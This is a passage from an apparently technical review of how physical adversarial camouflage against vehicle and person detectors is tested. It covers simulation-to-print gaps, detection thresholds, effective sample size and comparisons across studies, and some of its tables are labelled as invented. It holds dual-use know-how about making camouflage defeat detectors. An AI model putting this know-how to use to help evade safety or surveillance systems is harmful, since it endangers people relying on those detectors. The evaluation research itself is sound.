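A serious weakness of the 1:12 comparison is that the renderings and photographs show the car under different conditions. The simulated camera viewed the car from every elevation up to directly overhead, with a quarter of its views above 67.5 degrees, while the photographs stop at 60 degrees. The simulation also combined four sun heights, one below the horizon, with four fog densities, one of them zero, so about three quarters of the renderings contain fog. The photographs were taken in sunlight, shadow and darkness, all without fog.

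Fog and steep views probably explain much of the low simulated baseline, but their effect on the gap is harder to judge. Fog hides the pattern as well as the car, so removing it from the simulation might increase the simulated effect and widen the gap. But a quarter of the photographs were taken at an elevation of exactly 0 degrees, where vehicle camouflage tends to be weakest, while the lowest quarter of the simulated views was spread between 0 and 22.5 degrees. This would make the physical effect look too small.

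Rendering the car again from the positions used for the photographs would solve most of this problem. This would take only 576 renderings, one for each photograph, and no new prints or photographs.

The study also tested a random pattern, but only in simulation. Under the unfamiliar weather, that pattern lowered the average AP by 13.8 points, from 72.9 to 59.1 percent. FCA lowered it by 28.3 points, so about half of FCA's effect there could have come from any unusual covering. If a random pattern had the same 13.8-point effect on the physical models, optimization would account for only about 4 points of FCA's 18.0-point effect on them.

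### The 1:18 test

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, tested a camouflage designed against four detectors at once. (This is not the Liu team that ran the 1:20 turntable test.) In their test, an attack succeeds when the detector's confidence in the camouflaged car is below 50 percent. The table gives the ASR in percent in the simulator CARLA and on a 1:18 factory model, with the difference in percentage points.

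| Detectors | Simulated | Physical | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four used in the design | 76.81 | 65.71 | 11.10 |
| Other convolutional networks | 82.08 | 72.76 | 9.32 |
| Other transformers | 79.99 | 70.63 | 9.36 |

These are among the smallest differences reported for a printed vehicle camouflage, but they are differences between raw scores, and the paper gives no success rate for the plain car in either setting. If, for example, the detectors' confidence was below 50 percent in 5 percent of the plain renderings and 20 percent of the plain photographs, subtracting these rates would give gaps of 24 to 26 points instead of 9 to 11. If the plain car was harder to detect in simulation, the true gaps would be smaller than those in the table.

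The team attributes the decline mainly to CARLA's scenes, which don't exactly match the places where it photographed the model. This is plausible because success in its simulation depended strongly on the view. Most earlier patterns did much worse from the side at a low elevation than from the front, the rear or above. The team's own pattern lost the least from that view, but more low side views in the physical test would still have lowered its average, even with a perfect print.

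However, this explanation is untested, and the printed film could also have lowered all three scores. The film is matte PET with an aluminum layer, and its colors and reflections may differ from those of the simulated surface. Rebuilding one of the physical scenes in the simulator and scoring the original texture there would separate the two explanations. If the ASR stayed near 80 percent, the scene could not be the main cause. The paper lists an accurate reconstruction of the real surroundings as future work.

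### Gaps between simulators

Some patterns lose most of their effect even before they are printed, when they are moved to a more realistic renderer. In 2023, Suryanto and colleagues put four camouflages on a car in Unreal Engine 4 (the game engine behind CARLA), which simulates shadows and reflections more realistically than the renderers used to design them. The table gives YOLOv3's AP@0.5 in percent, where a higher value means the detector found the car more reliably.

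| Pattern | Original renderer | Unreal Engine 4 | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 88.55 | 96.09 | 7.54 |
| FCA | 52.05 | 92.28 | 40.23 |
| DTA | 16.91 | 41.95 | 25.04 |
| ACTIVE | 1.28 | 7.29 | 6.01 |

The plain car had an AP of 99.57 percent in Unreal Engine. The paper gives no AP for the plain car in the original renderers, so a fair gap can't be calculated. If the plain car's AP was about the same there, FCA's effect fell from about 48 points to 7, an 85 percent loss that occurred entirely in simulation.

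Suryanto and colleagues attribute the weak results of FCA and DAS to reflections, but texture conversion may also have contributed. The RAUCA study points out that both methods assign colors to small facets of the 3D model instead of optimizing a flat UV map. Turning those colors into a usable map involves stretching and reshaping, which can damage the pattern. The move to Unreal Engine may therefore have changed the texture as well as the lighting. Testing the converted texture in the original renderer would show how much the conversion reduced its effectiveness.

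The gap for the same pattern can even change sign depending on the simulation. FCA lowered the AP of Faster R-CNN by 13.8 points in a larger simulated test by Suryanto and colleagues, which used metallic car paint, and by 32.0 points in the RAUCA study's simulation, which imitated a matte sticker. On the physical 1:12 model the drop was 21.4 points, which is 10.6 less than in the RAUCA simulation but 7.6 more than in the other. The two simulations also differed in weather, camera positions and detector version, so the surface isn't necessarily the only reason their results differ. Because a gap is always measured against a particular simulation, the report should describe that simulation as carefully as the photographs.

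Simulations can also underestimate how well a pattern works. Suryanto and colleagues took 240 photographs of each of their 1:10 scale Tesla models, from eight directions, three distances and two ranges of elevation in each of five places. The camouflage lowered the AP of YOLOv3 by 82.1 points, compared with 63.4 in a simulation with five kinds of car, including that Tesla. It lowered the AP of YOLOv7 by 46.3 points, slightly less than the 51.0 in simulation. The team printed the version of its texture that had worked best against YOLOv3, which may not be the version used for the simulated averages. This could explain some of the apparent gain.

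### Why the gaps vary so much

The gap varies widely with the choice of detector and simulation, and it also depends on the test object. The 1:12 models had the same shape as the simulated car, so four of the six printed textures, including RAUCA and FCA, covered the parts of the car they were designed for. Di and colleagues had to refit their texture to another car, and 57 to 95 percent of the increase in miss rate disappeared, depending on the detector.

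The gap between simulated and physical success rates also depends on the detection threshold. Suppose a detector gives a simulated car a confidence of 0.1 with pattern A and 0.45 with pattern B in every image. Both are below a threshold of 0.5, so both patterns have an ASR of 100 percent. If printing and sunlight raise each confidence by 0.2, pattern A still succeeds at 0.3, but pattern B fails at 0.65. The same increase in confidence produces a gap of zero for A and 100 percentage points for B.

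This may be one reason why a strong pattern's success rate can appear unaffected by printing while a weaker one's falls sharply. It also means that two patterns with the same simulated ASR can differ greatly in how likely they are to fail once printed. Average confidence scores, or the ASR at several thresholds, would show the difference.

The mix of conditions can also raise or lower the physical score. In the clothing tests, the drop was much larger in a physical test with groups of people at up to 15 meters than in one with single actors standing at 3 meters. If a physical test uses easier views than the simulation, that advantage can offset a real loss from printing, so the gap may be near zero even when the loss is large.

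### Changing one stage at a time

A tester can extend the earlier check, which used a photographed flat print, to every stage of a test by changing one thing at a time and scoring after each change. The next table shows invented results for a model car, with AP in percent and the other columns in percentage points. The camera positions stay the same from the second row on.

| Stage | AP, plain | AP, camouflaged | Effect | Lost since the previous stage |
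|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rendering from a wide range of views | 76 | 10 | 66 | – |
| Rendering from the photographed views | 90 | 20 | 70 | −4 |
| Same rendering, with the photographed flat print as its texture | 90 | 32 | 58 | 12 |
| Model car indoors | 92 | 40 | 52 | 6 |
| Same model car outdoors | 90 | 48 | 42 | 10 |

The last column adds up to the total gap of 66 − 42 = 24 points. Half of the gap arose between the file and the flat print, so better printing would be worth trying before a new outdoor test. The second row is negative because the wide range of views understated the simulated effect. Without that row, the tester would have estimated the printing loss at 8 points instead of 12. A test on a full-size car adds a row for the change from the model outdoors to the real car.

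How much of the gap is assigned to each cause can depend on the order in which testers change the conditions. Suppose the effect is 70 points with perfect colors in soft light, 60 with printed colors in soft light, 62 with perfect colors in harsh light and 40 with printed colors in harsh light. Changing the print first assigns 10 points to printing and 20 to light, while changing the light first assigns 22 to printing and 8 to light. Of the 30 points lost, 12 are lost only when both problems occur together, for instance because pale printed colors are easier to overexpose. A simulator can produce all four combinations, so testers can measure this overlap instead of assigning it to whichever factor they change second.

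Hartnett and colleagues' printed patches had no effect in drone footage of a Jeep, and the team came closest to tracing such a failure stage by stage. Against a detector fine-tuned on aerial pictures of cars, the large digital patch lowered mean average precision from 0.45 to 0.00, while an unoptimized patch of the same size lowered it only to 0.27. A digital patch also worked on a picture of the desert site, so the new background alone did not explain the failure. The team then photographed the paper prints close up with a phone. The detector drew many false boxes on the prints, as intended, and none on a blank white wall. But it drew no false boxes on the patches in a phone picture of the Jeep with them attached.

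The prints therefore worked close up but failed once they were small parts of an outdoor scene. Hartnett and colleagues suspect that the change in size caused the failure. One of their digital patches would have measured 48 meters across at the scale of the satellite images used to design it, about 40 times the width of the 1.2-meter print. In a digital check, changing the patch's relative size to 89.5 percent was enough to remove its effect. This is good evidence that size mattered, although the checks used only a few example pictures, and patches designed with varying sizes did no better. The light also changed between the close-up and the Jeep, which may have contributed.

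Apart from the comparison of simulators and the turntable test of UV maps, other studies have examined these single stages:

- **Printing.** *DOEPatch* (2023) compared the hues of three patches before and after printing them on a cotton T-shirt and found similarities of 0.82 to 0.83. This measures how often each hue occurs, not how many detections the change cost. It also leaves out saturation, which Schack and colleagues found to be lower in a photographed print than in its file.
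- **Shape and camera.** The projection test in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* used a real camera and a real 3D shape in near darkness, but no ink, film or sunlight, so any loss would have to come from the shape, the projector or the camera.

None of these studies tested the same texture at every stage alongside a plain object. The gap in the full-size Audi test was attributed to lighting and distortion of the UV map, but measuring their effects was left to future work. Di and colleagues changed several factors at once between their three settings.

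The complete sequence needs little extra equipment. A team that already has a simulator, a model car and one good print can fill in the first four rows of the table indoors. The outdoor photographs cost the most, and they are much easier to interpret if the team knows how much of the effect remained after the indoor tests.

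## How many independent observations a test contains

A success rate from a physical test is an estimate that would vary somewhat if the team repeated the test. How much it would vary depends on the number of independent observations, which can be far smaller than the number of images. A two-minute video at 30 frames per second has 3,600 frames, but they all show one print on one car on one afternoon, and each frame is almost the same as the one before. A cloud that dulls the pattern's colors for a minute affects 1,800 frames.

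### The Wilson interval

A confidence interval shows how far chance alone could have moved a percentage. If a team repeated a test many times and calculated a 95 percent interval each time, about 95 percent of those intervals would contain the true rate. The simplest formula is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the observed share of successes and n is the number of independent observations. This formula works badly for small samples and for rates near 0 or 100 percent. For 18 successes in 20 trials it gives 77 to 103 percent. For 20 in 20 it gives a range of zero width, as if 20 trials could prove that a camouflage always works. The Wilson interval avoids both problems:

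center = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)

For a 95 percent interval, z is 1.96. The formula moves the center toward 50 percent, more so when n is small. For 18 successes in 20 trials, the center is 83.6 percent and the half-width is 13.7 points, so the interval runs from about 70 to 97 percent. For 20 successes in 20 trials, it runs from about 84 to 100 percent.

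In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, volunteers wore a printed patch 24 centimeters square at three distances (0.5, 1 and 1.5 meters) and three angles, with 20 trials for each of the nine combinations. The paper concludes that the patch works better at 1 to 1.5 meters than at 0.5, but it shows the success rates only in a graph, so the counts used here are hypothetical. If the patch succeeded in 18 of 20 trials at one distance and 14 of 20 at another, the confidence interval for the difference would run from −5 to +43 percentage points, so chance could explain the difference. Combining the three angles gives 60 trials per distance, and 54 successes in 60 would narrow the interval for the success rate at that distance to between 80 and 95 percent.

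The paper calls the 20 trials independent but doesn't explain what changed between them. The trials may be close to independent if the volunteer walked away, came back and took up the position again each time. If they were 20 consecutive photographs of a person standing still, they are closer to one observation.

### Effective sample size

Other fields have the same problem. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* explains that individuals from the same farm, household or village tend to be alike, so a sample from a few such groups leaves more uncertainty than a random sample of the same size. The correction in *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* can be adapted to video:

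effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the total number of frames, m is the number of frames per clip and r is the correlation between results for frames in the same clip. If results from the same clip are no more alike than results from different clips, r is 0 and every frame counts in full. If the detector gives the same result throughout each clip, r is 1 and the effective sample size is the number of clips. According to *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*, a study of patients grouped by medical practice, intervals are generally too narrow if researchers ignore the grouping.

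Suppose a team has ten clips of 50 frames each, and r, the correlation between frames from the same clip, is 0.2. The 500 frames then provide as much information as about 46 independent frames, which is 500 divided by 1 + 49 × 0.2. Scoring 100 frames from each clip raises this effective sample size only to 48, while filming ten more 50-frame clips raises it to 93. No matter how many frames the team scores, the effective sample size can't exceed the number of clips divided by r, which is 50 for the first ten clips.

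Camouflage papers rarely, if ever, report r. In educational research most values lie between 0 and 0.20, but frames of one video are probably more alike than students in one seminar group. A team can estimate the correction from its own clips. Suppose the success rates of the ten clips, each with 50 frames, average 80 percent, with a standard deviation of 15 points. If all frames were independent, the standard deviation would be √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or 5.7 points. Since (15 / 5.7)² is about 7, the 500 frames carry about as much information as 71 independent ones, and r is about 0.12.

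### The 88 frames of the turntable test

Liu and colleagues, who filmed a 1:20 model car on a turntable, probably scored 88 frames for each version of the car, although a full turn produced about 840. They don't state the number, but it can be inferred from their main table of physical results, which has 54 percentages for nine versions of the car and six detectors. Every percentage matches a multiple of 1/88 after rounding. For example, 1.1 percent is 1/88 and 62.5 percent is 55/88. Only about one in eleven percentages with one decimal place would match by chance, so it is extremely unlikely that all 54 would. A total of 176 frames would also fit, but only if all 54 counts were even.

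If this inference is right, Faster R-CNN's 9.1 percent means it found the camouflaged car in 8 of 88 frames. If the frames were independent, the 95 percent Wilson interval is about 5 to 17 percent. If the team took 44 frames from one turn at each of its two camera elevations, the number of frames per turn (m) is 44, and even a modest correlation (r) between frames from the same turn widens the interval considerably. The values of r in the table are assumptions.

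| Assumed r | Effective sample size | 95 percent interval for the 9.1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88 | 5 to 17 |
| 0.05 | 28 | 3 to 25 |
| 0.2 | 9 | 1 to 41 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1 to 58 |

At an r of 0.2, scoring all of the roughly 1,680 frames in both turns would have raised the effective sample size only from 9.2 to just under 10.

The main result is large enough to hold after this correction. Faster R-CNN found the plain car in 72 of 88 frames. At an r of 0.2, the interval for that rate is 49 to 95 percent, which doesn't overlap with the interval of 1 to 41 percent for the camouflaged car. Smaller differences are less certain. DINO found the car in 5 frames with the older pattern, FCA, and in 11 with the team's own. Even if all frames were independent, the interval for that difference would be −2 to +16 points, so the test doesn't establish that FCA works better against DINO.

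### A success rate of 100 percent from 15 images

The projector test in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* had an attack success rate of 100 percent on 15 images. The study used two kinds of pattern, one that imitates the vehicle's immediate surroundings and one that imitates something typical of the scene, such as a tree. The team scored four images with the first kind and five with the second for scenes from the aerial dataset LINZ, and three with each kind for scenes from COCO.

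The sample was too small for a reliable AP or a stable success rate. In a group of three images, one detection would lower the success rate from 100 to 67 percent.

The rule of three gives a quick limit for results like this. If an attack never fails in n independent trials, its true failure rate is probably below 3/n. The rule comes from finding the failure rate f at which a run of n successes would have only a 5 percent chance:

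(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the failure rate f is roughly 3/n. For 15 images, f is 20 percent, so the true success rate could be as low as 80 percent. This approximation is too pessimistic for very small samples. The exact solution is 18 percent for 15 images and 63 percent for three, where the approximation gives a useless 100 percent. Three successes out of three are therefore still compatible with a true success rate of 37 percent.

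The count of 15 successes also depends on unusually high confidence thresholds, 0.948 for LINZ and 0.806 for COCO. The team chose these thresholds for the best balance of precision and recall on other images. For two of the four groups, which together contain eight images, the study gives only upper limits on confidence, 0.55 and 0.71. At the common threshold of 0.5, some of those eight images might have counted as detections. If two did, the success rate would be 13 in 15, or 87 percent, with a Wilson interval of 62 to 96 percent. All 15 images also involved the same projector, phone and nearly dark room, so we can't tell from them how much the result would vary with other equipment or light.

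### What to repeat

The effective sample size corrects for similarity between frames within the clips that a team filmed. If the team tested only one print in one week, the correction can't show how another print or another week would have turned out. To generalize about prints, weeks or any other condition, the team has to test more than one of each.

| Claim | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| This print hides this car at this place today | Separate runs, with the camera set up again each time |
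| The texture still works after printing | Prints of the same file |
| The clothes work on people in general | Wearers, with garments in several sizes |
| The camouflage works on cars in general | Cars of different shapes |
| It works outdoors | Sites and days |
| The design method produces effective textures | Textures that the team optimized from scratch |

Taking more images of the same people doesn't replace testing more people. The 2026 test of clothing against visible-thermal detectors produced 5,220 pairs of images from 116 videos, all of the same five volunteers. For a claim about people in general, the effective sample size is at most 5/r, where r is now the correlation between results for the same wearer. If r is 0.1, the 5,220 pairs count as at most 50 independent ones.

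The last row of the table matters because optimization starts from random values and can produce a different texture each time. The 2026 patch study repeated its optimization from four random starting points and got similar results in simulation. It doesn't report a physical comparison of the four patches, so its physical results support a claim about the patch it printed more than about the method. Running more detectors on the same photographs shows how the result varies between detectors, but it adds no new prints, cars or days.

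The Peugeot test by Di and colleagues used one car, one wrap and one main daytime session for each version. If the 394 photographs were split evenly and all independent, the confidence interval for YOLOv5's 13.13-point rise in miss rate would be about 7 to 19 points. The changes for YOLO11 (+2.96), SSD (−1.40) and Faster R-CNN (−3.20) could all be due to chance.

The photographs of each version also fall into 12 groups, one for each combination of four car headings and three camera positions. If r is 0.2 within each group, 197 photographs provide about as much information as 48 independent ones, and the interval for YOLOv5 widens to between 1 and 25 points. This interval still leaves out the difference between the two sessions, which the team would have needed several sessions of each kind to measure.

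### Resampling whole clips or days

The bootstrap is a method that estimates uncertainty from the differences between clips, so it doesn't need a value for r. It has three steps:

1. From a test with six clips, draw six at random, putting each one back before the next draw. One clip may appear twice and another not at all.
2. Calculate the success rate over the six drawn clips.
3. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95 percent of the results is the interval.

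Suppose a test has six clips of 50 frames each, and the camouflage succeeds in 90 percent of frames in five clips but only 30 percent in the sixth. The overall success rate is 240 out of 300, or 80 percent. A Wilson interval that treats the frames as independent runs from 75 to 84 percent. In the bootstrap, a draw without the bad clip gives 90 percent, and each appearance of that clip lowers the result by 10 points. The bad clip appears at most twice in 94 percent of draws and at most three times in 99 percent, so the bootstrap interval runs from 60 to 90 percent.

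The team should draw whole clips rather than single frames, because drawing frames would again treat them as independent. If the six clips came from three days, the team should draw days and keep all the clips from each day together. The method can only reuse what the team filmed, so the interval is usually too narrow when there are only a handful of days. With a single day, every draw is identical and the interval has zero width.

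### Alternating plain and camouflaged runs

In a paired design, the team films the plain and the camouflaged object close together in time and analyzes the difference within each pair. Pairing removes most of the variation that affects both versions equally. The next table shows invented miss rates in percent for five days, with the difference in percentage points.

| Day | Plain | Camouflaged | Difference |
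|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 33 | 28 |
| 2 | 20 | 52 | 32 |
| 3 | 10 | 38 | 28 |
| 4 | 35 | 67 | 32 |
| 5 | 15 | 45 | 30 |

The average effect is 30 points. Treating the two middle columns as unrelated samples gives a wide interval, 12 to 48 points, because the miss rates vary so much from day to day. Using only the five daily differences gives an interval of 27.5 to 32.5 points. Both calculations use Student's t distribution, which widens the interval because there are only five days of data.

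The order of the runs within a day also matters. Suppose fading light raises the miss rate by 5 points from each run to the next, and the camouflage adds 30 points. If the team films two plain runs and then two camouflaged ones, the miss rates might be 10, 15, 50 and 55 percent, and the camouflage appears to add 40 points. In the order plain, camouflaged, camouflaged, plain, the rates would be 10, 45, 50 and 25 percent, and the average difference is the correct 30 points. This order cancels only a steady change. Tossing a coin each day to decide which version comes first helps when the change is less regular.

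Alternating between plain and camouflaged runs is practical for clothes, stickers and pairs of model cars, but not for a full wrap. In a bootstrap of paired data, the team resamples whole days, keeping each day's plain and camouflaged runs together.

### Why samples stay small and what they can still show

The need for permission keeps samples small, as do the cost, time and changing weather that Di and colleagues describe. A new site may need the owner's consent, a drone flight may need approval from the aviation authority, and a test with more volunteers may need another ethics review. But another minute of video costs almost nothing, which helps explain why tests have many frames but few sites, days and wearers.

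Conference papers also have page limits, and simulated comparisons usually take up most of the space. The projector study used 728 aerial and 400 ground-level images for its digital tests and 15 images for its physical test. It gives the physical count only in its supplement.

Teams can often use their time better, without a larger budget, by recording more clips with fewer frames in each. Measuring a success rate of about 80 percent to within 10 percentage points takes about 61 independent observations. If r is 0.2, a team can get these from either 14 clips of 50 frames or 18 clips of 10 frames. The second plan needs four more clips but reduces the number of frames that need hand-drawn boxes from 700 to 180.

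A small test can still show that a failure is possible. The projector team photographed the plain and camouflaged versions of each vehicle from the same position, and reports that projecting and photographing the plain version hardly changed the detector's confidence. Suppose the detector found all 15 plain versions and missed all 15 camouflaged ones. If the pattern made no difference, each pair would have been equally likely to show the opposite result, and the chance of all 15 favoring the attack would be 1 in 2¹⁵, or 1 in 32,768. If only six of the pairs were independent, the chance would still be only 1 in 64. Such a result would be good evidence that the patterns caused misses in that room, but not of how often they would cause misses elsewhere.

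One counterexample can also disprove a general claim. YOLOv5 still detected a single wrapped Peugeot 83 percent of the time, which is enough to show that full-coverage camouflage doesn't always hide a real car. Estimating how often it does hide one would require testing more cars and wraps on more days.

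## Why results from different papers are hard to compare

Each team chooses its own object, camera, detector and scoring rule, and each choice can change the published percentage even if the camouflage stays the same. This makes it hard to combine results from several papers, which would otherwise be the easiest way to cover more cars and wraps. *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin et al., 2023), a study of patches on road signs, calls it impossible to compare physical tests across papers because of such differences.

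### The choices behind a headline number

The table compares six physical tests of vehicle camouflage. Average precision (AP) does not use a single confidence threshold. The last column gives the result when the detector draws a good box around the car but labels it "truck".

| Study | Object and coverage | Camera positions | Main score | Confidence threshold | IoU threshold | Car labeled "truck" |
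|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* (RAUCA) | 1:12 Audi E-Tron, whole body | 24 directions, 4 elevations, 2 distances | AP@0.5 | none | 0.5 | missed |
| Liu and colleagues | 1:20 Chevrolet Impala, part of the body | full turn on a turntable, 2 elevations | share of frames with a detection | 0.5 | not in the rule | unclear |
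| Li and colleagues | 1:24 Audi Q5, printed sections | around the car, 3 distances, 3 places | AP@0.5 | none | 0.5 | missed |
| *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* | 1:24 Audi E-Tron, printed pattern | full circle, 3 elevations, 3 distances | AP@0.5 | none | 0.5 | missed |
| *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* | 1:18 factory model, printed film | various angles and distances | attack success rate | 0.5 | not in the rule | unclear |
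| Di and colleagues | full-size Peugeot 307, whole body | around the car at 2 distances, plus a rooftop | miss rate and AP@0.5 | 0.25 for miss rate | 0.5 | missed |

At least four of these studies tested Faster R-CNN on the plain car. The detector's AP was 95.9 percent on the 1:12 model, 99.5 percent on the 1:24 Audi Q5 and 97.4 percent on the Peugeot. On the turntable, it found the plain car in 81.8 percent of frames, but its AP might well have been higher.

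How a paper calculates the attack success rate (ASR) can matter as much as the threshold. Hingun and colleagues calculate it only over signs that the detector found without the patch. Averaged over 11 classes of sign, Faster R-CNN missed 20.2 percent of plain signs and 50.5 percent of signs with a small patch, and the ASR was 39.2 percent. From the same images, a paper could report the patch's effect as 50.5 percent, 39.2 percent or an increase of 30.3 percentage points.

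Some papers count a wrong label as a successful attack. This makes sense for a stop sign, because an automated vehicle that mistakes it for a speed limit sign won't stop, but less sense for a car labeled "truck", since the vehicle would brake for either. The number of wrong labels also depends on the detector's classes. Detectors trained on COCO have separate classes for cars, buses and trucks, but a detector with a single "vehicle" class can't confuse them.

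Two detectors with the same name can have different weights. In one study, large patches raised the miss rate by 45.7 points for an ordinary Faster R-CNN, but by only 10.8 points for a version trained to resist patches. A paper therefore has to identify the exact weights, not just the type of network.

Changing the car can also change the result. In simulation, the RAUCA study applied the earlier method ACTIVE to three cars and tested each one with the same six detectors. ACTIVE lowered the average AP by 53.1 points on an Audi E-Tron, 39.8 on an Audi A2 and 21.8 on a Nissan Patrol.

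More coverage usually helps the attack, but not always. Liu and colleagues simulated two earlier methods, CAC and FCA, on part of a car's body and on all of it. Full coverage raised CAC's average ASR over six detectors from 62.6 to 82.7 percent. For FCA, it raised the ASR on three detectors by 2.8 to 14.8 points and lowered it on the other three by 6.5 to 7.9 points. The whole-body patterns were probably optimized separately, so coverage may not be the only difference.

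The camera's route determines how often each view counts toward the average success rate. Suppose a camouflage succeeds in 80 percent of side views and 20 percent of front and rear views. A test with half side views and half front or rear views would give 50 percent, but a camera facing oncoming traffic, which sees only the fronts of cars, would give 20 percent.

### The same scores at two thresholds

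Suppose a detector draws a correctly placed "car" box in each of ten photographs of a camouflaged car, and again in ten matching photographs of the plain car. The invented confidence scores are:

- Camouflaged: 0.05, 0.12, 0.28, 0.31, 0.34, 0.38, 0.42, 0.47, 0.55, 0.81
- Plain: 0.44, 0.62, 0.71, 0.78, 0.80, 0.84, 0.86, 0.90, 0.91, 0.93

At a threshold of 0.25, two of the camouflaged scores are too low to count as detections, so the ASR is 20 percent. At 0.5, eight are too low, and the ASR is 80 percent. Subtracting the clean baseline doesn't remove the difference. The detector misses none of the plain cars at 0.25 and one at 0.5, so the effect of the camouflage is 20 percentage points at the lower threshold and 70 at the higher one.

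Both thresholds appear in the table of studies. The projector test in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* used a threshold of 0.948. At that threshold, the hypothetical detector would miss every car, plain or camouflaged.

Like the projector team, Hingun and colleagues choose a separate threshold for each detector. This is fairer than one fixed value, but readers need to know each threshold. A graph of the ASR at every threshold from 0.05 to 0.95, for the plain and the camouflaged object, would let readers compare studies at any threshold in that range.

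### Rival methods remade by a competing team

In most papers, researchers compare their own camouflage with earlier patterns, which they have to print and apply themselves. They use the same detector and scoring rule for every pattern, but their choices can still put the older ones at a disadvantage.

The RAUCA study used the textures that the earlier teams had published. It describes the comparison as fair because DAS and FCA came from similar experiments and because DTA and ACTIVE produce general textures. The second reason has some support, since Suryanto and colleagues designed ACTIVE so that one texture could go on different vehicles without a specific UV map.

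Using the published textures avoids the risk of reproducing a method badly, but the test conditions can still favor one method. The main simulated test used the same 16 combinations of sun and fog as RAUCA's design, and the same sticker-like surface. When the team designed its texture with only one kind of weather and a paint-like surface, the average AP was 23.3 percent, slightly worse than ACTIVE's 22.0. The full version reached 8.2. Much of RAUCA's simulated lead seems to come from the conditions it was designed for. But it also led in 16 other kinds of weather, so its advantage wasn't limited to the exact settings used in the design.

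Printing added another difference. The team enlarged the square patterns of DTA and ACTIVE by an amount the supplement doesn't give, and that amount determines how large each shape appears in a photograph.

Liu and colleagues printed every texture at the same size and shape, so no method gained from covering more of the car. But CAC and FCA were designed to cover the whole body. In simulation, the team's own pattern had an ASR of 89.8 percent on Faster R-CNN. CAC had 54.3 percent on the same area and 79.1 percent on the whole car, which reduces the new pattern's lead from 35.5 points to 10.7. Equal area is the right condition for comparing patterns, but full coverage is better for comparing complete camouflages. The physical test included only the equal-area versions, some of them cut from printed renderings.

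Li and colleagues tested RAUCA and three other earlier patterns on an Audi Q5. RAUCA's published texture is a UV map for an Audi E-Tron, so if they used that map, they had to fit it to a different body. Their own pattern did best, with an AP of 52.9 percent on Faster R-CNN. RAUCA had reached 47.1 percent in its own paper, a stronger result because lower AP means worse detection. The two tests used different cars, prints and photographs, so their winners can't be ranked by their scores.

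The differences can be even larger for clothing. *VFACamou* (2026) reports a score of 93.02 for its own pattern on Faster R-CNN and 12.08 for an earlier one, AdvTexture. AdvTexture is most likely the 2022 texture by Hu and colleagues, who measured a mean ASR of 93.0 percent against the same type of detector on real T-shirts. One possible reason for the gap between the two AdvTexture results is that Hu and colleagues made a separate texture for each detector, and their YOLOv2 version never fooled Faster R-CNN. A competing team that prints the wrong version will get a very low score even if it does everything else correctly.

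In the first set of results in *VFACamou*, the paper's own pattern did better than the rival method UV-Attack on all eight detectors. In the second set, which is probably for textures designed against another detector, UV-Attack did better on five of the eight.

Before testing a rival pattern under new conditions, a team can try to reproduce its published score with the original object, detector and thresholds. If the paper reports 85 percent and the team gets 40, something in the reproduction is different, and the team should find the difference before drawing conclusions about the pattern.

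### Missing and puzzling details

Sometimes a paper's description of its test can't be right as printed. The supplement to the RAUCA study gives camera distances of 5 and 10 centimeters, which may be misprints for 50 centimeters and 1 meter. The team may instead have meant 5 and 10 meters at full size, two of the distances it simulated, which would put the phone 42 and 83 centimeters from the scale model.

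The same sentence lists "eight azimuths per 15°". Eight directions would give 192 photographs of each car, not the reported 576. The tables are headed "%" but contain fractions such as 0.448. The text describes the difference between 0.497 and 0.448 as 5 percent, so 0.448 must mean 44.8 percent. In the table for unfamiliar weather, the six DTA values average 0.334, but the printed average is 0.287.

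None of these errors changes the study's main conclusion, but anyone who wants to repeat the test has to guess the distance.

Unpublished results are a more serious problem. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* tested its patches physically on detectors not used in the design, but left out the results because they weren't good enough to report. The paper is unusually open about this. If other teams leave out poor results without saying so, published black-box results will look better than those of a typical physical test.

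### Attempts at a common test

Four projects have tried to make tests of adversarial patterns easier to compare. All of them use flat patches.

Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) released *APRICOT*, a set of 1,011 photographs of 60 printed patches. Twenty volunteers each received three patches on matte card and photographed them with their phones in at least five public places, indoors and outdoors. Unlike camouflage, which is meant to hide an object, the patches were designed to make a detector report one that wasn't there, such as an apple or a suitcase.

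A patch counted as successful if it produced a box with a confidence above 0.30 and an IoU of at least 0.10 with the patch. A low IoU threshold makes this kind of attack look more successful because more boxes count as successes, but it makes camouflage look less successful because more boxes count as detections. Patches designed and tested on Faster R-CNN succeeded 89 percent of the time when pasted into pictures and 43 percent when photographed. When the box also had to have the intended label, the rates were 50 and 17 percent.

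These gaps don't measure the effect of printing alone. The pasted patches covered 5 to 25 percent of the image, while the photographed ones generally covered about 2 percent, and larger patches worked better. The comparison also lacks an unoptimized print as a control. Square patches often produced the label "kite" and round ones "doughnut", so some detections may have come from the shape alone.

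Hingun and colleagues used software to insert patches into existing street photographs, which let them test 14,651 real signs. For each sign, the software calculates the viewing angle and adjusts the patch's brightness and contrast to match. They checked the method by photographing 44 pairs of real signs with and without a printed patch.

On Faster R-CNN, a small patch had an attack success rate of 73.1 percent on simple synthetic signs and 39.2 percent in the realistic test. The kinds of sign that were easiest to attack also differed between the two tests, so the synthetic results couldn't be used to predict how sign types would rank in the realistic one. Matching the light had more effect than matching the angle, but the software adjusts brightness and contrast equally for red, green and blue, so it can't reproduce colored light. It also doesn't include folds, gloss or the curved panels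 of a car.

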